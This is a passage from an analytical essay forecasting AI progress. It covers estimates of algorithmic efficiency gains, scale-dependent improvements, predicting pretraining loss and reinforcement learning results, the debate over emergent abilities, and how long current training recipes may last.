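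Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, got round this by putting 179 models and 38 benchmarks on a single scale. They fitted a formula in which a model's score depends on the gap between its capability and the benchmark's difficulty, and a model scores 50% when the two are equal. Models that took several benchmarks link the easy tests to the hard ones. Epoch AI uses the same approach for its Epoch Capabilities Index, a single score for each model. The second step relates capability to training compute:

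**capability = k × ln(compute) + b**

The slope k measures the benefit of extra compute when the methods stay the same, and b reflects the quality of the methods. Ho, Denain and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, because Meta trained the four models in each generation with the same recipe at different sizes. The average k was 0.168. Among frontier models, b rose by 0.297 a year. To match one year of that improvement through compute alone, a developer would have to multiply compute by e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6.

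The estimate of "about 6x" a year is much less secure than it looks because it depends on k, which comes from just twelve models, all made by one company. A lower k means that compute helps less, so better algorithms must explain more of the improvement. The Llama 2 models gave a k of 0.20 and a rate of 4x a year, while the Llama 3.1 models gave 0.12 and 20x. Across the three model families, the rate ranged from 1x to 50x a year.

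### Frontier progress and catch-up progress

MIRI's estimate of 16x to 60x a year combines Epoch AI's estimates of training compute with capability scores from the firm Artificial Analysis. For each capability level, MIRI fits a line through the models that reached it with less compute than any earlier model.

A commenter on MIRI's post objected that two models, Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3, account for most of the result. Both are widely thought to have used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods. Suppose a wasteful developer is the first to reach some level of capability, using 4 × 10^26 operations, and a year later an efficient developer reaches it with only 10^25. The measured compute requirement has fallen fortyfold. But if the best methods of the first year would have needed only 6 × 10^25 operations, methods improved sixfold, and the rest of the fall is due to the first developer's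 waste.

MIRI replied that the fall was still 16- to 26-fold a year at three capability levels that include neither model. The objection therefore casts more doubt on the top of the range than on the bottom.

Even the bottom of the range is well above the other estimates, because catch-up progress differs from frontier progress. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to repeat an existing result. Frontier progress is the improvement in the best available methods, which determines what the leading developers can do for the first time. Unlike leaders, followers know that the result is possible and can train on the outputs of a stronger model (distillation). Ho, Denain and colleagues removed distilled models from their analysis because the compute for a distilled model's final training run leaves out the compute used for its teacher model.

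| Estimate | Evidence | Fall in compute per year | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | Experiments, extrapolated to 2012–2023 | 2.1x | – |
| Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues | Loss of 231 models, 2012–2023 | 2.8x | 1.5x to 64x |
| Ho, Denain and colleagues | 38 benchmarks, models up to 2025 | 6x | 1x to 50x |
| MIRI (catch-up) | Capability scores, 2023–2025 | – | 16x to 60x |

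Forecasting when the first transformative system will arrive requires the frontier rate, while the catch-up rate matters for how soon others could follow. If the first system took 10^28 operations, a catch-up rate of 16x a year would reduce the requirement to 10^26 in about 20 months, and a rate of 60x a year would do so in about 13 months. At 3x a year, it would take more than four years.

### Improvements that grow with scale

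All these estimates give a single rate, as if an improvement saved the same proportion of compute in a small run as in a large one. Hans Gundlach and colleagues at MIT tested that assumption by trying to identify which inventions produced the 22,000-fold gain.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* started with a small modern Transformer and undid one improvement at a time, including changes to the optimiser, which adjusts the parameters, and to the way the model represents word order. For each change, it measured how much more compute the model needed to reach the same loss. Most of the improvements had cut the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, including the switch to the Transformer itself, they cut it by a factor of 7.9. Multiplying the separate savings would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap. Even with allowances for better data, tokenizers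 and sparse designs, the total at this scale was under 100.

Gundlach and colleagues then trained models of different sizes to see whether the savings grew with model size, and found that for most of the changes they did not. A modern Transformer and one without the post-2017 improvements got better with compute at almost the same rate, so the modern one kept a nearly constant advantage.

The result was different when they compared Transformers with LSTMs, the older architecture that Transformers replaced. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as a Transformer to reach a fairly easy target and 29 times as much to reach a harder one. The factor was 77 when extrapolated to the typical compute of 2017.

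The reason is a difference in exponents. Suppose the part of the loss that training can remove falls in proportion to C^−a for an LSTM and C^−b for a Transformer, where C is compute. To match a Transformer trained with C operations, an LSTM needs an amount proportional to C^(b/a). The Transformer's saving is therefore:

**saving ∝ C^(b/a − 1)**

If the exponents a and b are equal, the saving is the same at every scale. If b is larger than a, the saving grows as compute increases, so the improvement is scale-dependent.

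The other scale-dependent change corrected a mistake. In 2020 Jared Kaplan and colleagues published a scaling law that led developers to put too much of any extra compute into parameters and too little into data. The Chinchilla rule of 2022 fixed this. The two rules nearly agree for small training runs and diverge for large ones, so the error wasted little compute until runs became huge. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* suggests that this is partly why the error lasted two years.

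Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, switching from LSTMs to Transformers improved efficiency by a factor of 352, correcting the scaling rule by 3.7, and everything else by 2.6. Together these multiply to about 3,400, or 2.1x a year since 2012. The first two gains, which depend on scale, account for 88% of the total when measured in logarithms. The total is about 15% of the 22,000-fold gain they set out to explain.

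The measured rate of progress depends on the algorithm it is measured against. If researchers had discovered nothing after the modern sparse Transformer, and developers simply trained it with 4.1 times as much compute each year (the historical trend), algorithmic efficiency would still rise by 63% a year relative to LSTMs. Progress relative to dense Transformers would be zero, because sparse Transformers would have a constant twofold advantage over them.

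Those figures imply that the saving over LSTMs grows roughly as C^0.35, so each tenfold increase in compute multiplies it by about 2.2. If compute stopped growing, so would the saving. Some of the progress that seems to come from a steady supply of new inventions may therefore come from a few old ones becoming more valuable as developers use more compute.

The argument extrapolates a long way from small experiments, in which the largest Transformer had 29 million parameters. LSTMs might also do better if researchers spent years tuning them at scale, as they have with Transformers. But the two changes still explained most of the gain when Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the exponents by 25% in either direction.

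The historical data don't settle this either. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues tried versions of their formula with exponents that changed over time, and these predicted held-out results about as well as the version they chose.

### Two calculations for the same year

A developer can avoid much of this problem by comparing its methods with last year's instead of those from 2012, but it still has to decide how much compute to use in the comparison. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) explains this choice with made-up numbers.

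Suppose a company trains its best model of 2025 with 10^25 operations, and its best model of 2026 with 3 × 10^25 operations and newer algorithms. The company calculates from the scaling curve of the 2025 algorithms that matching the 2026 model with them would have taken 10^26 operations. Dividing 10^26 by 3 × 10^25 gives a gain in algorithmic efficiency of about 3.3x.

The company could instead train a smaller model with the 2026 algorithms and 10^25 operations, the amount it used the year before. If the 2025 algorithms would need 2.5 × 10^25 operations to match this smaller model, the gain is 2.5x. Both answers are correct, but the larger one includes the extra benefit the new algorithms get from the larger run.

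The larger figure is right for projecting a frontier where training runs keep growing at the same pace. In the example, the 2026 model is equivalent to ten times the compute of the 2025 model, and 3 × 3.3 is about ten, while 3 × 2.5 is only 7.5. If runs stop growing, for example because power is short, the smaller figure is the better guide.

Davidson guesses that companies calculate the rumoured gains of "10x/year" in the first way. He also thinks they compare methods every few months. Compute grows only modestly between comparisons, so scale-dependence would inflate the result only slightly, by a third in his example. An estimate that spans a decade, during which compute grew a millionfold, can be inflated far more. The companies' calculations are private, and Davidson calls on them to publish the figures that would test his guess.

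### Algorithms and compute at the frontier

In December 2026 Kaplan wrote that algorithmic progress had dominated the growth of model capabilities in recent years. This would be a change from 2014–2023, when compute contributed more. Ho, Denain and colleagues' benchmark estimate supports a weaker claim. In their data, frontier capability rose by 0.55 units a year, and better algorithms accounted for about 0.30 of that, or slightly more than half.

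A rough calculation with newer models supports Kaplan. Meta used 4 × 10^25 operations to train Llama 3.1 405B in 2024. A 2026 Claude model used under 10^26, which is at most 2.5 times as much. With a k of 0.168, that increase adds at most 0.15 units of capability, or about three months of progress at the rate up to 2025. Nearly all of the improvement over the two years must therefore have come from something other than a larger training run. The comparison somewhat overstates the contribution of algorithms, because Llama 3.1 405B was inefficient for its time.

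Much of that "something other" still takes compute, since a final run is only a small part of Anthropic's research and training budget. An algorithmic gain measured on the final run can therefore depend on a lot of compute used outside that run, and projecting the gain as if it required no compute would be a mistake.

Kaplan also expects that a developer could stay at the frontier without ever using more than 10^26 operations on one run, even if it did nothing to limit the pace of its research, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on his article. If that happens, the size of the largest run will be a very poor indicator of capability.

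Estimates of algorithmic progress also depend on how performance is measured. According to 机器之心, an analysis by METR found that OpenAI's pretraining loss had fallen about 4 to 10 times as fast since early 2026 as before, without a comparable acceleration in its scores on the capabilities index. A researcher who measured progress at a fixed loss would therefore find a larger increase in algorithmic progress in 2026 than one who used a fixed benchmark score.

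### Projecting 3x and 10x a year

A plausible range for frontier algorithmic progress is about 3x to 10x a year. The low end is close to the historical estimate and to the 2.5x gain that Kimi reported between its last two models. The high end is the rumoured rate inside leading companies.

| Years ahead | Gain at 3x a year | Gain at 6x a year | Gain at 10x a year | Ratio of highest to lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
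| 2 | 9 | 36 | 100 | 11 |
| 5 | 240 | 7,800 | 100,000 | 410 |
| 14 | 4.8 million | 78 billion | 100 trillion | 21 million |

Meta's Hyperion site could support a training run of 1.3 × 10^28 operations in late 2028. With two years of algorithmic progress, that run would match one of between 1.2 × 10^29 and 1.3 × 10^30 operations at 2026 efficiency. This elevenfold range is tolerable, and similar to the uncertainty about how much compute a developer will use.

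By 2040, projections using the two rates differ by a factor of 21 million. The low and high cases for physical compute in 2041 differed by a factor of about 12,500, so on these assumptions algorithms contribute far more to the uncertainty in effective compute than spending and chip prices do.

The disagreement is smaller in capability than these factors suggest, because capability rises with the logarithm of compute. With a k of 0.168, a factor of 11 corresponds to about 0.4 units, or nine months of progress at the rate up to 2025. A factor of 21 million corresponds to 2.8 units, or about five years of progress. For comparison, the gap between GPT-4 and GPT-5 was about 1.05 units. A five-year error in a fourteen-year forecast is serious, but people can plan around it. The conversion assumes that k stays constant over a range of compute that nobody has tested.

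A fourteen-year projection of algorithmic progress cannot mean that the compute needed to match a given model falls tenfold every year. At that rate, matching a 2026 model trained with 10^26 operations would take only 10^12 operations by 2040, which one H100 can perform in a few thousandths of a second. That is enough to train a model with 100,000 parameters on about 1.7 million tokens, the length of a dozen or so books. A model that small could not hold a frontier model's knowledge. If the compute fell threefold a year instead, one H100 would need about 15 hours, which is less absurd but still hard to believe.

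The compute needed for a fixed level of performance must stop falling at some point. Frontier progress can continue for longer, because each year's comparison is made at a higher level of performance and usually a larger scale. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues similarly warned that their own trend was not compelling evidence that extremely small models could match much larger ones. A forecaster who multiplies yearly frontier gains together can estimate what the largest runs of 2040 might achieve, but shouldn't use the result to predict what someone could do with a laptop.

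### Whether the rate will last

The main argument for a slowdown is that algorithmic progress depends on growing compute. If most gains come from scale-dependent improvements, a shortage of power, chips or money would reduce both the size of training runs and the benefit of existing methods. It could also make new methods harder to find. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest past advances needed a lot of compute to develop and validate. A researcher limited to small experiments might have discarded them.

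Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) use this link in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*. In their model, investment in compute also produces algorithmic progress, so when compute growth slows, algorithmic progress slows too. They note that the model rules out a runaway acceleration from software alone. Because this is an assumption, the forecast is not evidence against such an acceleration.

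Anthropic's disclosure is evidence against the version of this argument in which progress requires ever-larger final training runs, since models trained with under 10^26 operations advanced the frontier in 2026. But Anthropic's total compute was growing about fourfold a year at the time, which allowed more and larger experiments. The version in which research compute drives progress is untested, because nobody has yet observed a leading developer whose total compute stopped growing.

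It is also unclear whether big ideas will keep coming. Two changes in eleven years produced most of the gain that Gundlach and colleagues could explain. If changes of that size arrive at random, that count is statistically consistent with a true average anywhere from one every year and a half to one every 45 years. A smooth trend fitted to this record will therefore look more reliable than it is.

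The argument that algorithmic progress will continue is that new sources of gain have appeared when needed. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate that the move to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, was equivalent to multiplying pretraining compute by about ten, though these models cost more to run. The record up to 2023 does not include this gain. Estimates of progress are also higher for recent years than for earlier ones, although differences in method explain part of the increase.

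Progress had not slowed by late 2026 either. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) summarises a METR report which found capabilities at Anthropic advancing about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with no strong diminishing returns so far. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects progress to accelerate further as AI takes on more of the research, even if training runs barely grow.

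Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* treats scale-dependence as only weak evidence against projecting past rates forward, which seems right for the near horizon. Developers' compute is still growing quickly, so the conditions that produced recent gains should mostly hold until 2028, and a projection is more likely to miss an acceleration than a slowdown. For 2040, a forecaster should make algorithmic progress depend on the compute forecast instead of multiplying the two as if they were independent. If compute growth stalls in 2030, algorithmic progress will probably slow too, unless AI systems are by then doing the research on existing chips.

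## What can be predicted while the training recipe stays fixed

A developer that keeps its training recipe fixed can predict the pretraining loss of a very large run from much smaller ones. Predicting what the finished model will be able to do is much harder, and a forecast of the compute that transformative AI needs depends on both predictions.

### Predicting the loss of a large run

*Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) uses the sentence "I really like chocolate" to show how to calculate loss. A tester gives the model the first three words and looks up the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss is the negative natural logarithm of that probability, averaged over every token in the test text. A model that gave each correct token a probability of 40% would have a loss of 0.92.

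The standard formula comes from Hoffmann and colleagues' 2022 work on Chinchilla:

**L = E + A/N^a + B/D^b**

L is the loss, and N and D are again the numbers of parameters and training tokens. E is the loss that an infinitely large model would still have with unlimited training text. It is above zero because text is partly unpredictable. For example, many words could follow "I really like". The second and third terms are the penalties for having too few parameters and too little training text. A and B set the size of these penalties, and the exponents a and b set how quickly they shrink as N and D grow.

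To use the formula, a developer trains many small models of different sizes on different amounts of text, with the same methods and mix of data. It measures each model's loss on the same held-out text and fits the formula's five constants to the results. It can then predict the loss of a planned run from the run's N and D. Hoffmann and colleagues trained over 400 models and estimated E at 1.69, A at 406.4, B at 410.7, a at 0.34 and b at 0.28. For Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens, these constants give a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94.

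In 2024 Tamay Besiroglu and colleagues at Epoch AI reconstructed much of the data from a chart in the 2022 paper and found that the published constants fitted the data poorly. Their own fit put E at 1.82. The table applies both sets of constants to runs with 20 tokens per parameter.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Parameters | Tokens | Loss, 2022 constants | Loss, 2024 constants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
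| 1.2 × 10^20 | 1 billion | 20 billion | 2.58 | 2.53 |
| 1.2 × 10^22 | 10 billion | 200 billion | 2.13 | 2.13 |
| 1.2 × 10^24 | 100 billion | 2 trillion | 1.91 | 1.96 |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 1 trillion | 20 trillion | 1.80 | 1.88 |
| 1.2 × 10^28 | 10 trillion | 200 trillion | 1.75 | 1.84 |

The two fits agree at about 10^22 operations, but their predicted losses differ by about 0.1 at 10^28. That gap is larger than the reduction in loss the 2022 constants predict from the last hundredfold increase in compute. So even with a fixed recipe, a loss forecast becomes less reliable as the planned run gets further from the test runs.

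The best-known success is OpenAI's prediction of GPT-4's final loss on internal code that was not in the training data. According to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI made the prediction shortly after the training run began, without using any partial results, and it was highly accurate. OpenAI used a simpler formula, L(C) = aC^b + c, where C is training compute, b is negative and c corresponds to E. It fitted the formula to models trained in the same way with at most a ten-thousandth of GPT-4's compute.

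OpenAI published the prediction only after it had succeeded, so outsiders can't tell how often such predictions fail. But the method is cheap enough to use routinely. For a run of 10^26 operations, the largest test run would take 10^22 operations and cost about $14,000 at the price used earlier. Outsiders can't make this kind of prediction for a frontier model, because they don't have the developer's data or methods.

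### Predicting the results of reinforcement learning

Kaplan calls loss useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining, but pretraining loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning stage. Forecasting the gains from that stage requires a separate scaling law, and the evidence for one is newer and covers a much smaller range of compute.

In 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) showed that the accuracy of its o1 model on AIME, a difficult school mathematics exam, rose smoothly as reinforcement learning compute increased. Khatri and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, looked for a formula that would predict such gains. They measured the pass rate, the share of held-out problems a model solves, and found that an S-shaped curve fitted it much more stably than the power laws used for pretraining:

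**R = R₀ + (R_max − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)^s)**

R is the pass rate after C units of reinforcement learning compute. R₀ is the starting pass rate, R_max is the ceiling, and C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half the possible gain. The exponent s sets how steep the curve is. Two training methods can differ in ceiling as well as speed, so the one that does better in a short run may do worse in a long one.

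The experiments took more than 400,000 GPU-hours. In the main test, Khatri and colleagues fitted the curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and extended it to 100,000, and the later results stayed close to it. This is encouraging, but the test extrapolated compute by a factor of two, compared with 10,000 for the prediction of GPT-4's loss. If each GPU did the work of an H100 at 40% utilisation, the full 100,000 GPU-hour run took about 1.4 × 10^23 operations, roughly 1/700 of 10^26.

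Extrapolating much further is hard because different curves can fit the same early results. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) compared the S-curve with a log-linear law, in which every doubling of compute adds the same number of points. Both matched the observed results almost perfectly. Their extrapolations were very reliable up to twice the compute for mathematics and average scores, but less so for coding and planning, where training was noisier.

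Suppose a model starts with a pass rate of 20%, has a ceiling of 60% and has now reached 40%. If s is 1, the S-curve and a log-linear law with the same slope at that point both predict a pass rate of 33% at half the current compute and 47% at twice the current compute. At 100 times the current compute, the S-curve predicts 60% and the log-linear law predicts 86%. A developer might not see the ceiling until it had used most of the compute needed to reach it.

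The constants also change with the model that enters reinforcement learning. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), a survey that now covers the work of Khatri and colleagues, reports that a larger, sparse model overtook an 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of the reinforcement learning compute. Both models followed an S-curve, but the smaller model's curve would not have predicted the larger model's results. Khatri and colleagues tested the models on the same kind of problems used in training, so their formula does not forecast performance on unfamiliar tasks.

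### The dispute over emergent abilities

Loss falls smoothly as compute grows, but scores on particular tasks often do not rise smoothly. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei et al., 2022) calls an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so forecasters could not have predicted it by extrapolating the smaller models' scores. On simple arithmetic such as three-digit addition, GPT-3 models scored close to zero until training compute reached about 2 × 10^22 operations, and then accuracy rose sharply. For Google's LaMDA models, the rise came at about 10^23 operations, so the threshold for one model family did not hold for the other.

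Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues replied in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that many of the jumps came from how researchers scored the answers. Suppose a model must get all ten tokens of an answer right. If it gets each one right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets the whole answer right with probability p^10.

| Accuracy per token | Chance that all ten are right |
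|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 70% | 3% |
| 90% | 35% |
| 97% | 74% |

Accuracy per token can rise steadily while the score on whole answers stays near zero and then jumps. When Schaeffer and colleagues gave GPT-3 partial credit for nearly correct arithmetic answers, the jump largely disappeared. They also found that over 92% of the emergent abilities reported on BIG-bench, a large collection of tests, appeared under two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit.

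This explains many sudden jumps well, but it solves only part of the forecasting problem. Much valuable work is like a sum, which is wrong if even one digit is wrong. If a task has 1,000 steps that must all succeed, raising the reliability of each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance of finishing from 0.004% to 37%. Models that can detect and fix their own mistakes will do better. A forecaster could predict the jump by tracking the reliability of each step, but would have to know beforehand which steps matter and how to measure them.

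More sensitive tests can help with near-term forecasts. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will score zero on a test of 100 questions about nine times out of ten. With many thousands of attempts, testers could see the success rate rising from 0.01% to 0.1% and have some warning of what a larger model might do. They would get no warning about a task that no current model completes.

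Using models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, OpenAI also successfully predicted one of its abilities directly: its pass rate on a subset of HumanEval, a set of short programming problems. The subset left out the 15 hardest problems. OpenAI acknowledged that some abilities remained hard to predict. On one task, which asked whether a bet had been sensible regardless of how it turned out, earlier models had become worse as they grew. Extrapolating their scores would have predicted a further decline, but GPT-4 did very well.

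### How often task scores follow loss

To forecast abilities, forecasters usually predict the loss from compute and then the task score from the loss, often after transforming the score so that the relationship looks linear. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reviewed existing data on the second step and found a close fit to a linear law in only 39% of cases. They also found that seemingly harmless changes to the experimental setup could completely change the trend.

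The 39% figure means that a forecaster needs evidence for each ability, and can't assume that performance on one task will track loss because performance on another did. It is not the chance that a given forecast about a frontier model will be right. The results that get the most attention may also be the ones with the cleanest trends.

Average scores over many tests are more predictable than scores on individual tasks, because irregularities in the tasks partly cancel. Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%* studied 19 open-weight reasoning models with 8 billion to a trillion parameters. A simple formula based on each model's pretraining loss and release date explained 90% of the variation in their scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index.

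In that formula, a model released a year later than another with the same loss scores 6.9 points higher on the index. That is 52% of the yearly improvement in the best open-weight models (95% interval: 35% to 75%). The result was similar whether Ivanov measured loss on code, web text or other material. Ivanov doubts anyone can assume that it applies to closed models, but if it does, about half of recent progress would not show up in the loss.

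### OpenAI's loss levels

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the loss of 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed set of its own code. This gave outsiders their first chance to compare loss with abilities across several generations of OpenAI's models. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) argued that progress in predicting text is key to understanding the advance of AI. Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, found in the same data that loss has fallen faster since early 2026.

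Lorica notes that improvements in loss have accompanied advances in reasoning, mathematics and cybersecurity (*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, 2026). Readers of the chart may therefore try to match each new ability to a level of loss. Eliezer Yudkowsky replied that "not one soul upon the Earth" had predicted which abilities would appear at which level (quoted in Don't Worry About the Vase, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, 2026).

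Yudkowsky's point is slightly unfair to outside forecasters, since they had not seen most of these losses. But OpenAI had, and it showed in 2023 that it could predict such a loss in advance. Its HumanEval prediction comes closest to a counterexample, but it covered one coding test rather than the abilities people most wanted to anticipate. Pachocki does now offer a forecast of this kind. According to Lorica, he thinks a burst of breakthroughs in AI training algorithms could come as early as 2027, partly through the work of AI itself.

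The four models below show that loss only loosely constrains a model's abilities. The figures come from Kaplan's reply to Pachocki, as reported in oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026).

| Model | Pretraining loss | Anthropic's capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss: 0.904 and 0.876, which correspond to typical probabilities of about 40.5% and 41.6% for the correct token. Yet OpenAI reported that GPT-4o solved 12% of the 2024 AIME problems and o1 solved 74%. A forecast of o1's mathematical ability from its loss alone would have been badly wrong. The main difference was reinforcement learning, which taught o1 to reason at length before answering.

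Researchers at METR suggest that the connection is also loose because models differ in how well they use additional output tokens, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). A model that makes better use of a long chain of reasoning can score higher with little change in its loss. This is still a hypothesis, but it fits the comparison between GPT-4o and o1.

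The losses of different models may not be fully comparable either. Don't Worry About the Vase notes that OpenAI changed its tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If a new tokenizer puts more text in each token, each token is harder to predict, so the loss can rise even though the model is no worse. Unless OpenAI corrected for this, part of the small difference in loss between GPT-4 and later models may come from the new tokenizer.

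### From required abilities to required compute

To forecast the compute that transformative AI needs, a forecaster has to choose the abilities that would make an AI transformative, estimate the loss at which they appear, and then use the loss formula in reverse to calculate the compute that reaches that loss. Small errors in the estimated loss lead to very large errors in the compute forecast.

Suppose an automated scientist needed a loss of 1.80, measured as in the 2022 experiments. With the 2022 constants, that would take about 1.2 × 10^26 operations. A loss of 1.91 would take a hundredth of that, and a loss of 1.75 would take 100 times as much, so a range of 0.16 in the required loss becomes a 10,000-fold range in compute. With the 2024 constants, no amount of compute would reach 1.80, because E is 1.82. The developer would have to change its data or methods, and the old constants would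 no longer apply.

Nobody has a good way to estimate the required loss. An automated scientist would need many different abilities, and the last to appear would determine how much compute was necessary. A broad index could rise smoothly for years while the system still lacked an essential ability, such as noticing that a long project had gone wrong.

The problem is smaller over the near horizon. A run of 1.2 × 10^28 operations, close to what Meta's Hyperion site could support by mid-2028, takes 100 times the compute of a 1.2 × 10^26 run. With the 2022 constants, the extra compute lowers the predicted loss by only about 0.055. The numbers for current models will differ, but a developer could estimate them from its own test runs. If transformative AI came from scaling up pretraining under the same recipe, its loss would have to fall within a narrow, predictable range. The developer still could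 not tell from the formula whether any loss in that range would be low enough for transformative AI.

Over fifteen years, the loss required for transformative AI would change, because later models can do more with the same loss. If the 52% rate that Ivanov measured continued that long, models with an unchanged loss would gain as much as the open-weight frontier now gains in about eight years. Even a forecaster who knew the required loss under the 2026 recipe could therefore greatly overestimate the pretraining compute needed in 2041.

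## Estimating how long the training recipe will last

A scaling law applies only to the training recipe used in its test runs, so a forecaster who applies one to a future system also assumes that developers will keep that recipe. This is a reasonable assumption about the recipe's broad outline for a system two years away, but a poor one for a system fifteen years away. How poor depends on which changes are big enough to count as a new recipe.

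### The case for assuming today's methods

In 2016 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano described "prosaic AI", a system that can match human behaviour without any qualitatively new idea about how intelligence works. Developers would build it by scaling up and refining existing methods. Christiano put the probability of this at "more than 10%", but thought it should probably be the largest focus of safety research because researchers could start on it straight away. He also thought prosaic AI was much more likely if powerful AI came soon.

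Holden Karnofsky proposed nearcasting in 2022 for similar reasons. In his example, a company about a year away from transformative AI trains its model on many kinds of task with human feedback, roughly a thumbs up or a thumbs down for each attempt. He allowed for architectures better than the transformer but assumed that models would still learn by trial and error.

As an argument about forecasting, the case has four steps:

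1. A developer that finishes a system in two years must start the final training run within about eighteen months, because the longest runs last about six months.
2. Before then, it has to test the method on smaller models, prepare the data and adapt its software.
3. New methods have usually taken years to get from publication to the frontier. Google researchers published the transformer in 2017, three years before GPT-3. Christiano and colleagues published a way to train models on human preferences in the same year, five years before ChatGPT.
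4. The methods behind a system that is two years away therefore probably exist already.

A training method can exist without forecasters knowing about it, and outsiders can be unsure of the current recipe even after a model that uses it is released. When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it did not publish the full method. Interconnects' *Reverse engineering OpenAI’s o1* tried to work out the method from the company's general description, and *o1 a technical primer* considered four hypotheses about how the model worked.

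The third step may also be getting weaker. DeepSeek released its own reasoning model, R1, only four months after o1. A method that runs on existing chips and needs no new data can spread well within two years. AI systems that do research could also shorten the testing stage.

Karnofsky expected any nearcast to look silly in some respects in hindsight. He also saw a tension in his scenario, since a world close to transformative AI that still resembles today's would have to change very abruptly. Four years later, the general pattern of his example has held up well, because developers train general models by trial and error on many tasks. But much of the reward now comes from software that checks answers or runs tests, rather than from people's approval. Someone using the scenario to forecast data would have expected a growing need for human ratings and might have missed the demand for practice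 environments.

### Five changes since 2012

| Year | Change | What developers did differently |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Deep convolutional networks | Let many-layered networks learn what to look for in images, instead of designing the features by hand |
| 2017 | Transformer | Adopted an architecture whose advantage grew with compute |
| 2018–2020 | Large-scale pretraining | Trained one general model on a wide range of text, instead of a separate model for each task |
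| 2022 | Training on human feedback | Used people's ratings to turn a text predictor into an assistant |
| 2024 | Reinforcement learning for reasoning | Rewarded models for correct answers after long chains of reasoning |

The usual starting point is AlexNet, an image-recognition network that, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever's November 2025 interview* (2025), helped start the deep learning revolution. The later dates are partly a matter of choice, since pretraining, for example, became important gradually. In a February 2026 interview with Dwarkesh Patel, *Dario Amodei*, Anthropic's chief executive recalled that OpenAI trained GPT-1 on a narrow collection of literary text, and that it generalised poorly to other kinds of writing. He said models began to generalise only with GPT-2, which OpenAI trained on a much broader sample of web pages.

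Most of the changes added to the recipe without replacing earlier parts. Convolution is no longer central, but a typical frontier model of 2026 is still a deep network with a transformer architecture, pretrained on text and then adjusted using some form of human feedback. A forecaster who predicted in 2022 that those four elements would last until 2026 would have been right about all four but would have missed the stage of training behind many of the recent gains.

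These additions are also easy to miss in a forecast of algorithmic progress. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Steven Byrnes lists human feedback and reinforcement learning for reasoning among the changes that can't really be measured as efficiency gains. They let models do new things, so a forecaster who projects only efficiency gains on existing abilities will leave them out.

### Who foresaw the reasoning models of 2024

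Language models before o1 could write out their reasoning, but developers had mostly trained them to imitate text or produce answers that human raters liked. According to OpenAI, o1 learned through reinforcement learning to break hard steps into easier ones, detect its mistakes, and try another approach when the first one failed.

The new recipe let developers use additional compute for reinforcement learning or for longer reasoning on each question. Extra attempts raised o1's AIME score from 74% to 83% when OpenAI took the most common of 64 answers, and to 93% when a learned scoring function chose from 1,000. In the first reasoning models, the extra training added only around 1% to the compute used to train the original model, but the model might write about 30 times as much text per answer. A forecast of training compute could therefore have been accurate while missing a large increase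 in the compute needed to use the model.

Several people had predicted the direction of this change:

- In November 2016, Christiano wrote that a superhuman prosaic system would most likely be trained by reinforcement learning.
- Amodei says that a document he wrote in 2017, *The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis*, listed seven things that matter for progress. One was an objective that can keep scaling, such as predicting text or reaching a goal through reinforcement learning.
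- In 2019 the computer scientist Richard Sutton argued in *The Bitter Lesson* that general methods which make use of more computation win in the end. He named search as well as learning, and *o1 a technical primer* treats o1 as the missing search half.

According to Sequoia Capital's *Noam Brown, Ilge Akkaya & Hunter Lightman of OpenAI's o1 Research Team*, many leading laboratories had long hoped to combine language models with the kind of reinforcement learning behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go.

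Christiano's statement is the strongest evidence of foresight because he published it at the time. Amodei recalled his nine years later, and his recollection is slightly uncertain because he says GPT-1 had just come out when he wrote the document, which would make it mid-2018. None of the three predicted when reinforcement learning would start to work on language models. In his essay, Christiano also didn't mention first pretraining a model on most of the text on the web, which made the later reinforcement learning practical.

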